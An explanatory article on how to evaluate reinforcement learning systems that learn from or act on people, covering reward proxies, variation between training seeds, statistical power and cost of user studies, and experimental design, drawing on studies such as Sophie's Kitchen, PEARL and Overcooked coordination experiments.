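# Evaluating reinforcement learning systems that interact with human users

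## What is being evaluated when a learning system interacts with people?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number that scores each result, and adjusts its behaviour to get high scores more often. Researchers have long tested these methods on games and simulated machines. Many systems now also learn from people or act on them, including robots that a person corrects during training, programs that partner with people in cooperative games, health apps that choose when to send messages, and chatbots trained on human ratings. Evaluating such a system means finding out how well it works with the people who will encounter it, which a high score in a simulator cannot show alone.

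### Basic terms

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a clinical trial of a phone app for adults with high blood pressure. When the phone's location shows that someone has arrived at a grocery store or restaurant, the software decides whether to send a notification. The program that makes this choice is the *agent*. The *state* is the information it has at that moment: the time of day, whether it is a weekend or a holiday, the weather, what the person is doing, and whether they have opened the app in the past week. The two possible *actions* are sending and not sending. The *reward* is 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 if they do not. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In this app, it gives the probability of sending a notification, which might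 be 70% on a weekday evening at a restaurant and 20% on a Saturday morning at a grocery store (these numbers are invented).

An *episode* is one complete run of a task, and the *return* is the total reward the agent collects over it. Suppose an episode is a week with three shopping trips, and the person opens the app after the first and third, earning the agent a reward of 1 each time. The return is 2. Many methods give later rewards less weight using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). With γ at 0.9, the return for the same week is 1 + 0 + 0.81, or 1.81. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. The LowSalt4Life program uses a simpler method, a contextual bandit, which picks an action based on the current situation and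 ignores later effects. It therefore can't account for the chance that a reminder today makes the person more likely to ignore tomorrow's.

Chance also affects training. A neural network usually starts from random settings, and different early actions lead to different data, so two runs of one method end with different policies. The *training seed* is the random starting point of a single run. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a method to a subspecies of laboratory rat and the agent from one run to an individual animal. One rat's trip through a maze is not enough to judge the subspecies. A claim about a method likewise concerns all the policies it tends to produce, whereas a user normally interacts with just one of them.

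### Four roles for people

A person may be the system's teacher. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes Cobot, a software agent whose many users jointly created its reward function, as one of the first such systems. A recent example is HIL-SERL, a robot training method introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A human supervisor watches the robot practise and takes over when it goes wrong. On nearly all the tasks, the robots reached a 100% success rate within 1 to 2.5 hours of real-world training, and they needed fewer corrections over time. Other teachers score the system's behaviour or, in preference-based reinforcement learning, say which of two behaviours is better.

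In other systems the person is a partner. Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share the work of making and delivering soup, has become a common test of cooperation. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent called CECP in many computer-generated kitchens with a pool of simulated partners. They then paired it with 73 people in kitchens that were not used in training. The two players share one score, so a bad result may come from the agent's mistakes, the person's mistakes, or a mismatch between the habits of two reasonable players.

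The recipient of a system's actions neither shares a task with the system nor sets out to teach it. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports the PEARL trial, which enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users. For one group, an algorithm tried to change people's behaviour by picking a daily message to encourage walking. It had 12 actions, each combining one of six message themes with one of two delivery times. The reward was the proportional change in steps over the next 24 hours from the person's earlier average, so someone who normally walks 5,000 steps and then walks 5,500 yields a reward of 0.1.

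The last group is people who use assistants, of which ChatGPT is the best known. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that when a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, the model is the policy and its actions are tokens, the words or pieces of words it produces. The reward comes from human judgments of its answers. The raters are mostly not the people who later use the assistant, so it can please its raters and still serve some of its users badly.

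A recipient can also be a source of training data. Lee and colleagues retrained the PEARL model every week on the step counts of everyone in the reinforcement learning group.

### What a study can measure

The most obvious thing to measure is how well the finished policy performs, such as how often the robot completes the task or how many soups the two cooks deliver. These measures leave out what it took to train the policy.

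Robot studies show that testing only the finished policy can hide differences in training time and human effort. *Res-HIL* (2026) compares a new training method with HIL-SERL on fitting a peg into a hole. On the hard version of the task, the two methods ended with comparable success rates, but Res-HIL reached high success sooner and generally needed a person to control the robot for a smaller share of the time. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports final success, training time and intervention rate, which is the share of the robot's steps during which a person intervened. On an assembly task, its method reached 62.5% success in 122 minutes, while HIL-SERL reached 10.0% after 140 minutes.

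An intervention rate treats every minute of a person's attention as equal, but some minutes probably take more effort than others, and there is no single agreed measure of that effort. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) asked 144 online participants to teach in four ways, by demonstrating, by marking an example good or bad, by choosing the better of two, and by picking out the part of an example that was best or most telling. Participants found picking out parts the most demanding and the most frustrating, and it took them longest. The study also measured mental load by how quickly people reacted to a circle that changed colour, on the assumption that people react more slowly when their minds are busy. In the image-labelling half of the experiment, people reacted fastest during the activity they called hardest. Koppol and colleagues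 suspect that the longer task gave people more opportunities to respond.

The amount of feedback a system collects can be a poor guide to how informative that feedback is. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates in a virtual-reality workshop and rated whether a robot kept its distance. One group answered a prompt after every third delivery and gave an average of 9.2 ratings each. The other group rated whenever they liked and gave 5.2. Mental workload did not credibly differ between the groups, but the voluntary ratings tracked how safe people felt far better than the prompted ones did. Part of this difference may come from the timing of the prompts, since people are inclined to rate a robot favourably when it has just finished a job.

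How the person fares is a separate matter, covering workload, trust, frustration and any real benefit. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), another Overcooked study, used the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, after each session. After all the games, participants rated how likeable and safe the agent seemed and how smoothly the teamwork ran. Zhang and colleagues also asked their players about frustration, and found that the agent with the highest return was less frustrating than the others. An agent's performance and the person's experience need not agree, and many studies would not detect a difference. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of robots learning from human feedback, all of which had real participants and measured effects on people as well as on the robot. The studies most often measured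 satisfaction and mental workload. One measured trust, and one measured perceived safety.

Benefit is the hardest to measure because the reward is often only a proxy for it, so a policy can earn a high reward without anyone knowing whether it helped the patient. The LowSalt4Life team wanted people to choose food with less salt, which a phone cannot observe, so they rewarded the algorithm when people opened the app. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that this proxy gets worse as the treatment succeeds. Someone who has learned to shop well may stop opening the app, and the algorithm may then send fewer reminders even when reminders would still help them keep the habit. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that rewards in this field are frequently short-term proxies, and that durable health is a separate question.

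### The standard test in a simulator

The procedure for evaluating a learning agent is fairly settled when no people are involved. The researcher picks a fixed task, such as a maze, in which a program computes the reward exactly, and lets the agent train for a set number of steps. Patterson and colleagues prefer to count steps rather than episodes, because one agent may spend 9,999 steps in its first episode while another reaches the goal in 100, which gives the first agent far more experience to learn from. The researcher then plots return against steps to get a learning curve. The curve's final height shows how good the finished policy is, and its average also reflects how early the agent learned.

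In the maze that Patterson and colleagues use, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A near-perfect run of 15 to 17 steps therefore has a return of roughly 0.84 to 0.86. A single agent averaged 0.827 over its whole training, which looks excellent. When they then trained 30 agents with the same method, the gap between the best and the worst was large.

For this reason, experiments normally repeat training with several seeds. *GARDEN* (2026), a study of automatic reward design that uses Overcooked among other games, is typical of current practice. It trains ten policies per condition, using the same ten seeds for every reward, and reports the mean return with its standard error (the standard deviation across seeds divided by √10). *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) concludes that reliably identifying the best algorithm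 can take hundreds to thousands of seeds for each algorithm and environment. A ten-seed comparison can reveal a large difference, but it is weak evidence about which of two methods is better when they perform similarly.

A simulator can repeat a small game many times quickly. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,096 kitchens in parallel on one graphics processor, at about 30,000 frames a second. In their human test, they asked each of the 73 participants to play a 200-step game with each of six agents. At one game per agent, that is about 88,000 steps, which the simulator could run in about three seconds.

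Testing in a simulator assumes a fixed task, a world that the researcher can restart at will, and a reward that is known and correct. With human feedback, the reward is no longer known, because it is whatever the person has in mind. Kaufmann and colleagues note that evaluation in such cases often relies on human judgment, such as people's ratings of a language model's answers to test questions. Early work on human teachers mostly ignored this difficulty and treated a person's signal like any other reward from the environment, assuming that people would use the signal in the way the algorithm required.

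### Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. They built a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated robot, Sophie, has to learn to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. Sophie used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action in each state. The kitchen had about 10,000 states. Eighteen people trained the robot with a mouse. At any moment they could send a reward between −1 and 1, and they could click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. The algorithm ignored which object they clicked and applied every reward to the whole state. All but one of them taught Sophie the task.

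Q-learning treats a reward as a score for what has just happened, but many of the 18 participants used it to show Sophie what to do next. The clearest case is a positive reward for the empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf and Sophie faced it. No correct sequence of steps includes that situation, so the reward could only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 gave rewards to these objects while they were empty on the shelf. Q-learning credits such rewards to whatever Sophie did last.

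On average, 69.8% of people's rewards were positive, and most participants gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the task properly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people either wanted to encourage the learner or gave up on negative rewards because Sophie showed no visible reaction to them. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to tire of giving feedback. Participants apparently gave more feedback because they came to see that it was working, whereas Q-learning gains more from early rewards.

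The study was small, with eighteen participants and one game, and a software error cut four sessions short. The finding about guidance is also partly due to the interface, which let people point at objects but did not use that input. The exact percentages deserve little weight.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a later experiment in which participants trained a virtual dog whose behaviour the researchers had scripted. In the first two episodes the dog behaved badly, tolerably or well, depending on the group, and in the last episode every group saw it begin with the same middling step. People who had watched a bad dog tended to give that step positive feedback and the others tended to give it negative feedback, so they were grading improvement. Two algorithms that learn at different speeds can therefore receive different rewards for identical behaviour,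 even from the same teacher, and comparing their total rewards would partly measure the teacher's changing expectations.

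## Why is progress harder to measure with people than in a simulator?

In a simulator, researchers know the true reward and can repeat a test exactly, as often as they like. People differ from one another and change during a study, and their first encounter with a system can't be repeated. Recruiting more people averages out much of the resulting noise, and researchers can use a simple statistical model to estimate roughly how many people a comparison needs.

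### People cannot be reset or copied

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small neural networks to find a red ball in a grid world. Reveron-Fonseca repeated six of the training runs from the same seeds, and the resulting networks matched the originals bit for bit. Reveron-Fonseca also saved every finished network and tested it three more times on the same maps. The networks choose their actions partly at random, so the scores varied between tests, and this variation showed how much of a single score was luck.

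Researchers can't repeat a test on a person as they can in a simulator, because someone who has played a game once is no longer a newcomer. To estimate how the same newcomer would have done with a different agent, they can only test the same person, who now has some experience, or a different newcomer, who has different skills.

Testing with people is also slow. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which a person and an artificial partner herd cattle into a pen. Some of the agents trained in 20 parallel copies of the game, each running at 40 times normal speed, which gave about 800 seconds of play for every second of computing. For the test, the researchers recruited 71 students and lost nine to incomplete sessions or technical problems. The other 62 each played 24 rounds at normal speed. Online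 recruitment lets many people take part at the same time, but unlike parallel copies of a simulator, those people differ from one another.

### People differ

Balog and Zhai (2025) point out in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* that a user's behavior depends on the task, the system and the user's own characteristics, such as age, technical skill and preferences. Zhang and colleagues recruited Overcooked players aged 19 to 72. They trained a classifier to estimate a partner's skill from the activity inside their agent's network, then applied it to the human players. The people it rated as most skilled also reported the most experience with the game, though the ratings matched reported experience only loosely.

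Some differences between players affect every agent's score equally. A quick, experienced player will score well with almost any partner. Other differences affect how well a player fits with a particular agent. In one of the Overcooked kitchens, some of the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained preferred to move clockwise and others anticlockwise. A player who likes to go clockwise would work well with the first type and keep bumping into the second, while a player who likes to go anticlockwise would have the opposite experience. Neither type is better in general, but a small study could easily make one look better by happening to recruit more players who share its preference.

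### People change during a study

People usually get better at a game with practice and worse when tired. Suppose they score 5 points more in their second game than in their first, and everyone plays with agent A before agent B. Agent B will look 5 points better even if the two are equally good. Randomising the order balances out this difference on average, although it can't remove every effect of having played with the other agent first.

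How much people change during a study depends on the task. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), people worked with an AI teammate over four rounds. Rewards changed from round to round, and the researchers suspected that an improvement in the last round came from teams starting to develop a strategy. *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (2024) checked for the same problem in a balancing task and found that participants did not adapt enough to explain the differences that the researchers attributed to the assistants.

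A person may also adapt to the particular agent. This is harder to handle than general practice, because the agent has partly caused its partner's behaviour. *NestRL* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a version of Overcooked with several recipes, where both cooks must settle on the same one. Agents from earlier methods succeeded about 95% of the time with partners that followed a fixed plan, but only 35% to 56% of the time with simulated partners that adapted to them. The adaptive partners had learned to wait and see what the other cook would do. The agents often waited too, so neither committed to a recipe.

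When the researchers trained the same types of agent with adaptive partners, success rose to between 68% and 92%. All of these partners were programs, so the experiment shows how adaptation can ruin a good score, but not how often real people cause such a drop. In 2022, Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner.

### The true reward is often hidden

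The score in a game of Overcooked is known, but in many other applications researchers have to construct a reward from what they can observe. The LowSalt4Life team, for example, based its reward on how often people opened the app.

Gray, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Player Modeling via Multi-Armed Bandits*, wanted to motivate people to walk more. Each day their program showed a user the profiles of four other people. It could choose four who had walked less than the user, four who had walked more, or two of each. Nobody can observe motivation directly, so Gray and colleagues combined the number of steps *s* that the user took that day with a motivation rating *m* from 1 to 5:

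reward = ½ × [(s − average s) / (standard deviation of s) + (m − average m) / (standard deviation of m)]

The averages and standard deviations come from the user's own earlier days. If someone averages 6,000 steps a day with a standard deviation of 2,000, a day with 8,000 steps and an average motivation rating gives a reward of ½ × (1 + 0), or 0.5. The researchers chose to weight steps and motivation equally, and a different weighting could favour a different policy.

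Such a reward is also very noisy. To test their method before the user study, Gray and colleagues simulated players whose daily steps followed a curve fitted to real data, with a mean of about 8,700 steps and a standard deviation of about 5,200. Their procedure lasted 21 days, so each of the three options got seven days. The difference between two seven-day averages has a standard error of about 2,800 steps, so a real effect of 2,000 steps would usually be too small to detect in any one player.

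Users of a translation service provide even less information. Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University explains in his 2019 essay *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that they see one translation and at most react to that one. A provider may count it as a good sign if the user copies the text unchanged and a bad sign if the user edits it. But a sentence has many correct translations, and people judge them differently. How much they agree depends partly on how they are asked. In an experiment Riezler describes, raters agreed more when they scored translations on a five-point scale than when they chose the better of two, after researchers had adjusted the five-point scores for how strict or generous each rater tended to be.

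### Data from one policy do not show how people respond to another

Researchers can test image classifiers on the same labelled photographs for years, because the photographs don't depend on the classifier's answers. An interactive system, however, influences its own data. If an app has always sent its reminder at 6 p.m., its records contain no information about how people would react to one at 9 a.m. In a game or a conversation, the problem grows with every turn, because a different first move leads to a different reply and then to situations that the old records may not contain.

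Statistical methods can use old data to estimate how a new policy would perform, but only if the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one would take. Riezler notes that commercial systems tend to avoid such experiments because they would mean showing users output that the system rates as inferior. A company that always shows its system's best guess collects very little data about the alternatives. As a result, researchers often have to test each new version of a system with a new group of people.

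### How many people a comparison needs

The effect of all this variation on a study can be estimated by splitting a score into four parts:

score = *a* + *u* + *I* + *e*

Here *a* is the agent's average score across all people, which the researcher wants to know. The person effect *u* is how far above or below average this person scores, whichever agent they use. The person-by-agent effect *I* is how well this person suits this agent, and *e* is random variation in a single episode. The last three vary independently around zero, with standard deviations σ_u, σ_I and σ_e.

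Suppose that *n* people play *m* episodes with agent A and a separate group of *n* people play *m* episodes with agent B. Averaging over a person's episodes divides the variance of the luck by *m*, and averaging over people divides everything by *n*. The two groups are independent, so their variances add up. The variance of the difference between the two averages is

2(σ_u² + σ_I² + σ_e²/m) / n.

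In a within-participant design, each of *n* people plays *m* episodes with both agents. The researcher subtracts each person's score with B from the same person's score with A. The person effect *u* is in both scores and cancels out, which leaves

2(σ_I² + σ_e²/m) / n.

The following figures are invented, as an illustration. Let the true difference between the agents be 10 points, with σ_u = 30, σ_I = 10, σ_e = 20 and one episode per agent. The researcher uses the usual 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. These two choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the number of people is

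n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / (difference)²,

where V is the variance formula without the division by *n*. For separate groups V is 2 × (900 + 100 + 400), or 2,800, and *n* comes to about 220 people per group. For the within-participant design V is 2 × (100 + 400), or 1,000, and about 79 people are enough. Since the difference is squared, detecting one half as large takes four times as many people.

| Design | Episodes per agent | People in all, 10-point difference | People in all, 5-point difference |
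|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 1 | 440 | 1,760 |
| Separate groups | 4 | 346 | 1,382 |
| Within participants | 1 | 79 | 314 |
| Within participants | 4 | 32 | 126 |

Additional episodes help much more in the within-participant design, where luck is the main source of noise. With separate groups, most of the variance comes from differences between people, which more episodes per person cannot reduce. The person-by-agent effect remains even in the within-participant design, so this example would still need 16 people with unlimited episodes per person. People also get tired, and may play differently by the fourth game than they did in the first.

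Experimental psychologists have studied the same trade-off. *Power Contours* describes simulations in which everyone's true effect points in the same direction, and power can stay almost constant when researchers replace participants with more trials. The number of people matters more when people respond very differently. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* calculates that detecting a 10-point difference between two groups in a perception experiment takes 450 people with one stimulus and 205 with 16. Perception experiments differ from games with an artificial partner, but based on these numbers, needing several hundred people to compare separate groups does not seem unusual.

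Many studies of learning agents are much smaller. For example, bin Kamruddin and colleagues had 20 to 22 people in each of three separate groups. If their scores varied as much as those in the illustration, a study of this size would have 80% power only for differences of about 28 points or more, even with 24 rounds per person. They measured how closely each team's behaviour resembled that of two humans, and they did find differences between their agents, so either the effects were large or their measures varied less than the invented scores.

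A small study can also exaggerate a real difference. With 20 people in the within-participant design, the standard error is about 7 points, so a result has to reach about 14 points to be significant. The true difference is 10 points, so every significant result in the right direction overstates it.

The same calculation works inside a simulator, with maps in place of people. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, some maps were harder for every network, and this was the largest source of variation in the final scores. Both types of network faced the same 64 test maps, so this difference in difficulty cancelled out of the comparison. But the gap between the two types also varied from map to map. Estimating the gap to within 5 points took 21 seeds for those 64 maps and 178 for maps in general. Testing on more maps would reduce the uncertainty from this variation, and the simulator generates them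 automatically, whereas a user study would need more people.

### What the example costs

Zhang and colleagues paid each participant $11 for a six-game session with a median length of 34 minutes. At that rate, the 79 people in the within-participant example would cost $869, and the 440 in the separate groups would cost $4,840. For a 5-point difference, the totals would be $3,454 and $19,360. These totals exclude the recruitment platform's fee and the researchers' time. A session with one or two games would be shorter and cheaper, although people would still need a tutorial.

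The simulator that Zhang and colleagues used could run the 158 games in the within-participant example in about a second, if each game were as long as theirs. If its graphics processor rents for $2 an hour, this would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Four times as many games would take about four seconds. A team can therefore check every small change to its method in the simulator, but it has to choose carefully which versions to try with people.

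Simulators also make it faster to find out why one method is better. Reveron-Fonseca's first 60 training runs took about six and a half hours on a laptop and showed that a network with a memory beat one without by 25 percentage points. Another 128 runs, which took about a day, compared eight variants and unexpectedly traced most of the advantage to the memory network's ability to track how much time was left in the episode. A network without a memory did nearly as well when it received the time as an input. Testing each of those variants with people would have required more participants.

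### Variation between training runs

The calculation so far treats each agent as fixed. A comparison of training methods must also account for variation between seeds, because each seed produces a different policy. If the researcher trains *S* policies with each method and divides the participants evenly among them, this variation adds 2σ_s²/S to the variance of the difference, where σ_s is the standard deviation between seeds.

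That term doesn't depend on the number of people. With σ_s = 10 and eight seeds per method, it equals 2 × 100 / 8 = 25, so the standard error can't fall below 5 points however many people take part. The study with 79 people, which seemed to have 80% power, has about 37%, and with a million people it would have about 52%. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* describes the same ceiling in psychology, where participants respond to a limited set of stimuli such as words or pictures. If researchers want to draw conclusions about words in general, adding participants can't make up for too few words.

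A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic for some small networks. Reveron-Fonseca measured 8.7 points for networks with a memory and 8.2 for those without. With this much variation, it took 11 pairs of runs to detect a 10-point gap and 43 to detect a 5-point gap.

#### The work on seeds in simulators

Henderson and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2018 by changing only the seed while keeping every other setting of several algorithms fixed. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learning curves from different seeds did not overlap, which made comparisons between algorithms unreliable. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting a range of uncertainty with every average. They also proposed the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs to reduce the influence of a few extreme ones. According to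 the survey, several well-known improvements on Atari 100k, a benchmark of video games with limited training time, disappeared or reversed when Agarwal and colleagues accounted for uncertainty.

Policies trained with the same algorithm can perform very differently even when the range of uncertainty around their average score is narrow. That range shrinks as researchers add runs, while the spread between policies stays the same. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two common algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, in which a simulated figure learns to stand, the policies from one algorithm scored from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000. On another, about 30% of the same algorithm's runs failed, and the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the failures. This variation matters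 particularly for systems that people use, because a good average does not help a user who gets a failed policy.

A few runs can also agree by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran each of eight tasks 20 times with different seeds. On average, the 95% confidence interval narrowed from about 90% of the mean after two runs to 40% after three and 22% after five. But on two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar scores, and the interval was wider after 20 runs than after three.

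Practice has changed less than this history might suggest. *SoK* (2026) reviews 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. It finds that 38 do not discuss multiple training runs, 6 partly consider the variation between runs, and 22 report several runs and analyze the variation. According to the review, deep reinforcement learning papers often report five runs or fewer, though some statisticians and researchers recommend at least 20. These 66 papers can't represent all of reinforcement learning, but expensive training makes the problem hard to avoid in other fields too.

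#### Seeds in language-model training

Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning commonly use three seeds, if they check for variation at all. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports success rates for agents that write machine-learning programs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points across three seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trains models to write code. The standard deviation there was below 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion.

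These spreads are much smaller than those of the small networks. This may be partly because all the *MLToolBench* runs began from the same partly trained model. A standard deviation from three runs is also very imprecise. If scores follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Three seeds are still enough to detect a large effect. One of the two methods in *MLToolBench* led the other by about 21 points on familiar types of task, far more than differences between seeds could explain.

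Small tests also add noise. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a comparison on 36 test samples whose ranking changed when the test grew to 500. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) warns that the error bar researchers normally quote covers only the choice of test questions. In that project, variation between training runs was about twice as large. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that studies of reasoning models rarely explained how they standardised evaluation, even though reinforcement learning is very sensitive to random seeds.

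#### Seeds in studies with people

Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents with each method and drew one at random for each game, so their average reflects the method rather than one lucky policy. Eight seeds still leave the floor described above. A study with only one policy per method can show which policy people do better with, but not whether the difference comes from the method or the seed.

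bin Kamruddin and colleagues instead chose the two fastest agents from each of their two learning methods. This is a sensible way to choose a product, and it makes the study a comparison of good policies rather than typical ones. The effect can be large. If ten policies vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best two are on average almost 13 points above the mean. Their third agent followed fixed rules and had no seeds to choose from, yet its teams behaved most like pairs of humans. It is hard to say whether the selection helped or hurt the learning agents in that comparison, because a fast partner is not necessarily a humanlike one.

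If training is cheap, the best solution is to give every participant a freshly trained policy, so that the variation between seeds averages out along with the variation between people. In the example, 95 people would be enough for 80% power, but each method would need 95 policies. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion steps, which takes about 28 hours at their simulator's speed and costs $56 at the assumed price. At that price, it is cheaper to train about 27 policies per method and recruit 188 people. The computing costs about $3,000 and the participants about $2,070, so comparing the two methods costs nearly six times as much as the $869 comparison of two fixed agents.

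When a system learns directly from people, each training run with a new random seed takes up a person's time. The HIL-SERL robots needed 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task. At that rate, training 27 policies with each of two such methods would take 54 to 135 hours of supervision before the first test.

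## How is a user study designed so that its result can be trusted?

A user study recruits people to interact with one or more systems under set conditions. If people do better with one system, the researcher wants to be sure that the system caused the improvement, rather than practice, expectations or a lucky choice of participants. The Overcooked experiment by Zhang and colleagues includes most of the usual precautions and omits a few.

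The researchers tested whether CECP plays better than existing methods with unfamiliar people in unfamiliar kitchens. They compared it with five published methods. Four of these (FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE) had trained in the two kitchens used for the test. The fifth, CEC, had trained in many computer-generated kitchens, like CECP, but never in those two. Most of the competitors therefore had an advantage, which makes a win for CECP more convincing.

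### Choosing participants

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people, with a median age of 28.5, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Studies that recruit locally often get a narrower group. For example, *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a way for robots to learn which routes people prefer. All 25 participants came from a university campus, and none was older than 39.

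Participants' experience can affect which agent looks best, so studies usually ask about it. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes tests with Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Less experienced players did fairly well with AI partners, but experts did clearly better with other experts. Each group played few games, so the pattern is only suggestive, but a study that recruited only beginners could have missed it.

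A university ethics board approved the procedures before the experiment. Such boards check that participants know what they are agreeing to, that they can stop, and that the risks and payment are reasonable.

### Practice, order and hidden identities

Participants began with a tutorial round. Without one, they would learn the controls during their first real game, and whichever agent they played with first would get a lower score. Zhang and colleagues then assigned each person at random to one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each participant played one game with each of the six methods, in random order.

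Random order doesn't guarantee an even split. With 73 people and six methods, each method should come first about 12 times, but by chance it could easily be as few as 6 or as many as 18. A balanced order is more reliable. For four agents, a researcher could give equal numbers of people these orders:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

In a Williams design, each agent appears once in every position across the set of orders and comes directly after every other agent once. The second property matters because a game with a frustrating partner can make the next partner seem better. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) used this design in a study of 101 people who taught a simulated robot to set a table.

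Participants also shouldn't know which agent is the researchers' own, because they may rate it more generously. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that adapts to its partner over several games. The agents were identified only by randomly assigned colours, and the study was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the people running the sessions knew which agent was which. Response time can also reveal an agent's identity. In the Hanabi tests, the two AI agents needed different amounts of time to choose a move, so the researchers not only gave all players random usernames but also made the agents wait before acting, with longer waits when an agent was less certain. Zhang and colleagues do not report what their participants knew about the agents.

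For each game, the software picked one of a method's eight agents at random, to reduce the chance that a lucky seed would skew the results. On average, about nine people played with each agent.

### Measuring the outcome

The main measure in Overcooked is the return. Each soup is usually worth 20 points, so a 10-point difference in average return is half a soup per game. The return is objective, but it doesn't show why a team did badly. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports how often the two cooks blocked each other per soup delivered.

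Other measures depend on people's opinions. After each game, Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate seven statements from 1 to 5, including "The agent adapted to me when making decisions" and "The agent frequently got in my way." Such ratings are easy to collect, but people use the scale differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. Comparing each person's ratings of two agents removes much of this difference.

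A single statement may also fail to capture a broad idea such as teamwork. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires that measure it. One covers how cooperative a partner seems, including whether it is predictable and makes its intentions clear. The other covers the feeling of being a team. In three studies with 409 people in total, both questionnaires could distinguish better partners from worse ones. Matching versions for human partners allow a study to compare an agent with a person.

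When people rank agents, they have to choose between them. Wang and colleagues asked 36 people which of four agents was best, and 18 chose CooT. If people had chosen at random, a given agent would get 18 or more votes in only about one in 1,000 studies. But a ranking doesn't show how much better the winner was than the others, or whether it was any good.

The NASA-TLX workload questionnaire has six parts: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. Researchers often arrange the scales so that a higher number always means a heavier load, then average the six ratings. Ratings of 40, 10, 30, 20, 50 and 30 out of 100 give a workload of 30. Tung and colleagues used the questionnaire because a robot can learn quickly by asking questions that are hard to answer. Their method had a median workload of 1.83, against 2.33 and 2.67 for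 the two alternatives. These scores are clearly not on a 100-point scale, so they can't be compared directly with those from studies that use one.

### Deciding which data count

Some participants leave early, lose their connection or ignore the instructions. Researchers should decide how to handle these cases before they see the results, and ideally publish the rules in advance. Otherwise they may find plausible reasons to exclude participants whose data don't support the result they want.

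A study by Tung and colleagues shows how tempting it can be to remove outliers after seeing the results. In one task, participants had to teach a robot to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics. The researchers measured how closely the reward the robot learned matched the correct one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The median was 0.97 for their method and 0.75 for one of the alternatives, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few participants were outliers, possibly because they had not followed the instructions. Removing them afterwards might have made the difference significant, but the researchers reported it as not significant.

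Mirenzi and Admoni excluded 5 of 106 people for taking more than 100 minutes. The rule is clear and doesn't depend on how well anyone taught the robot, but they don't report when they chose it. Zhang and colleagues report no exclusion rules. Their gender percentages fit 72 people better than 73, so one person's answer may be missing.

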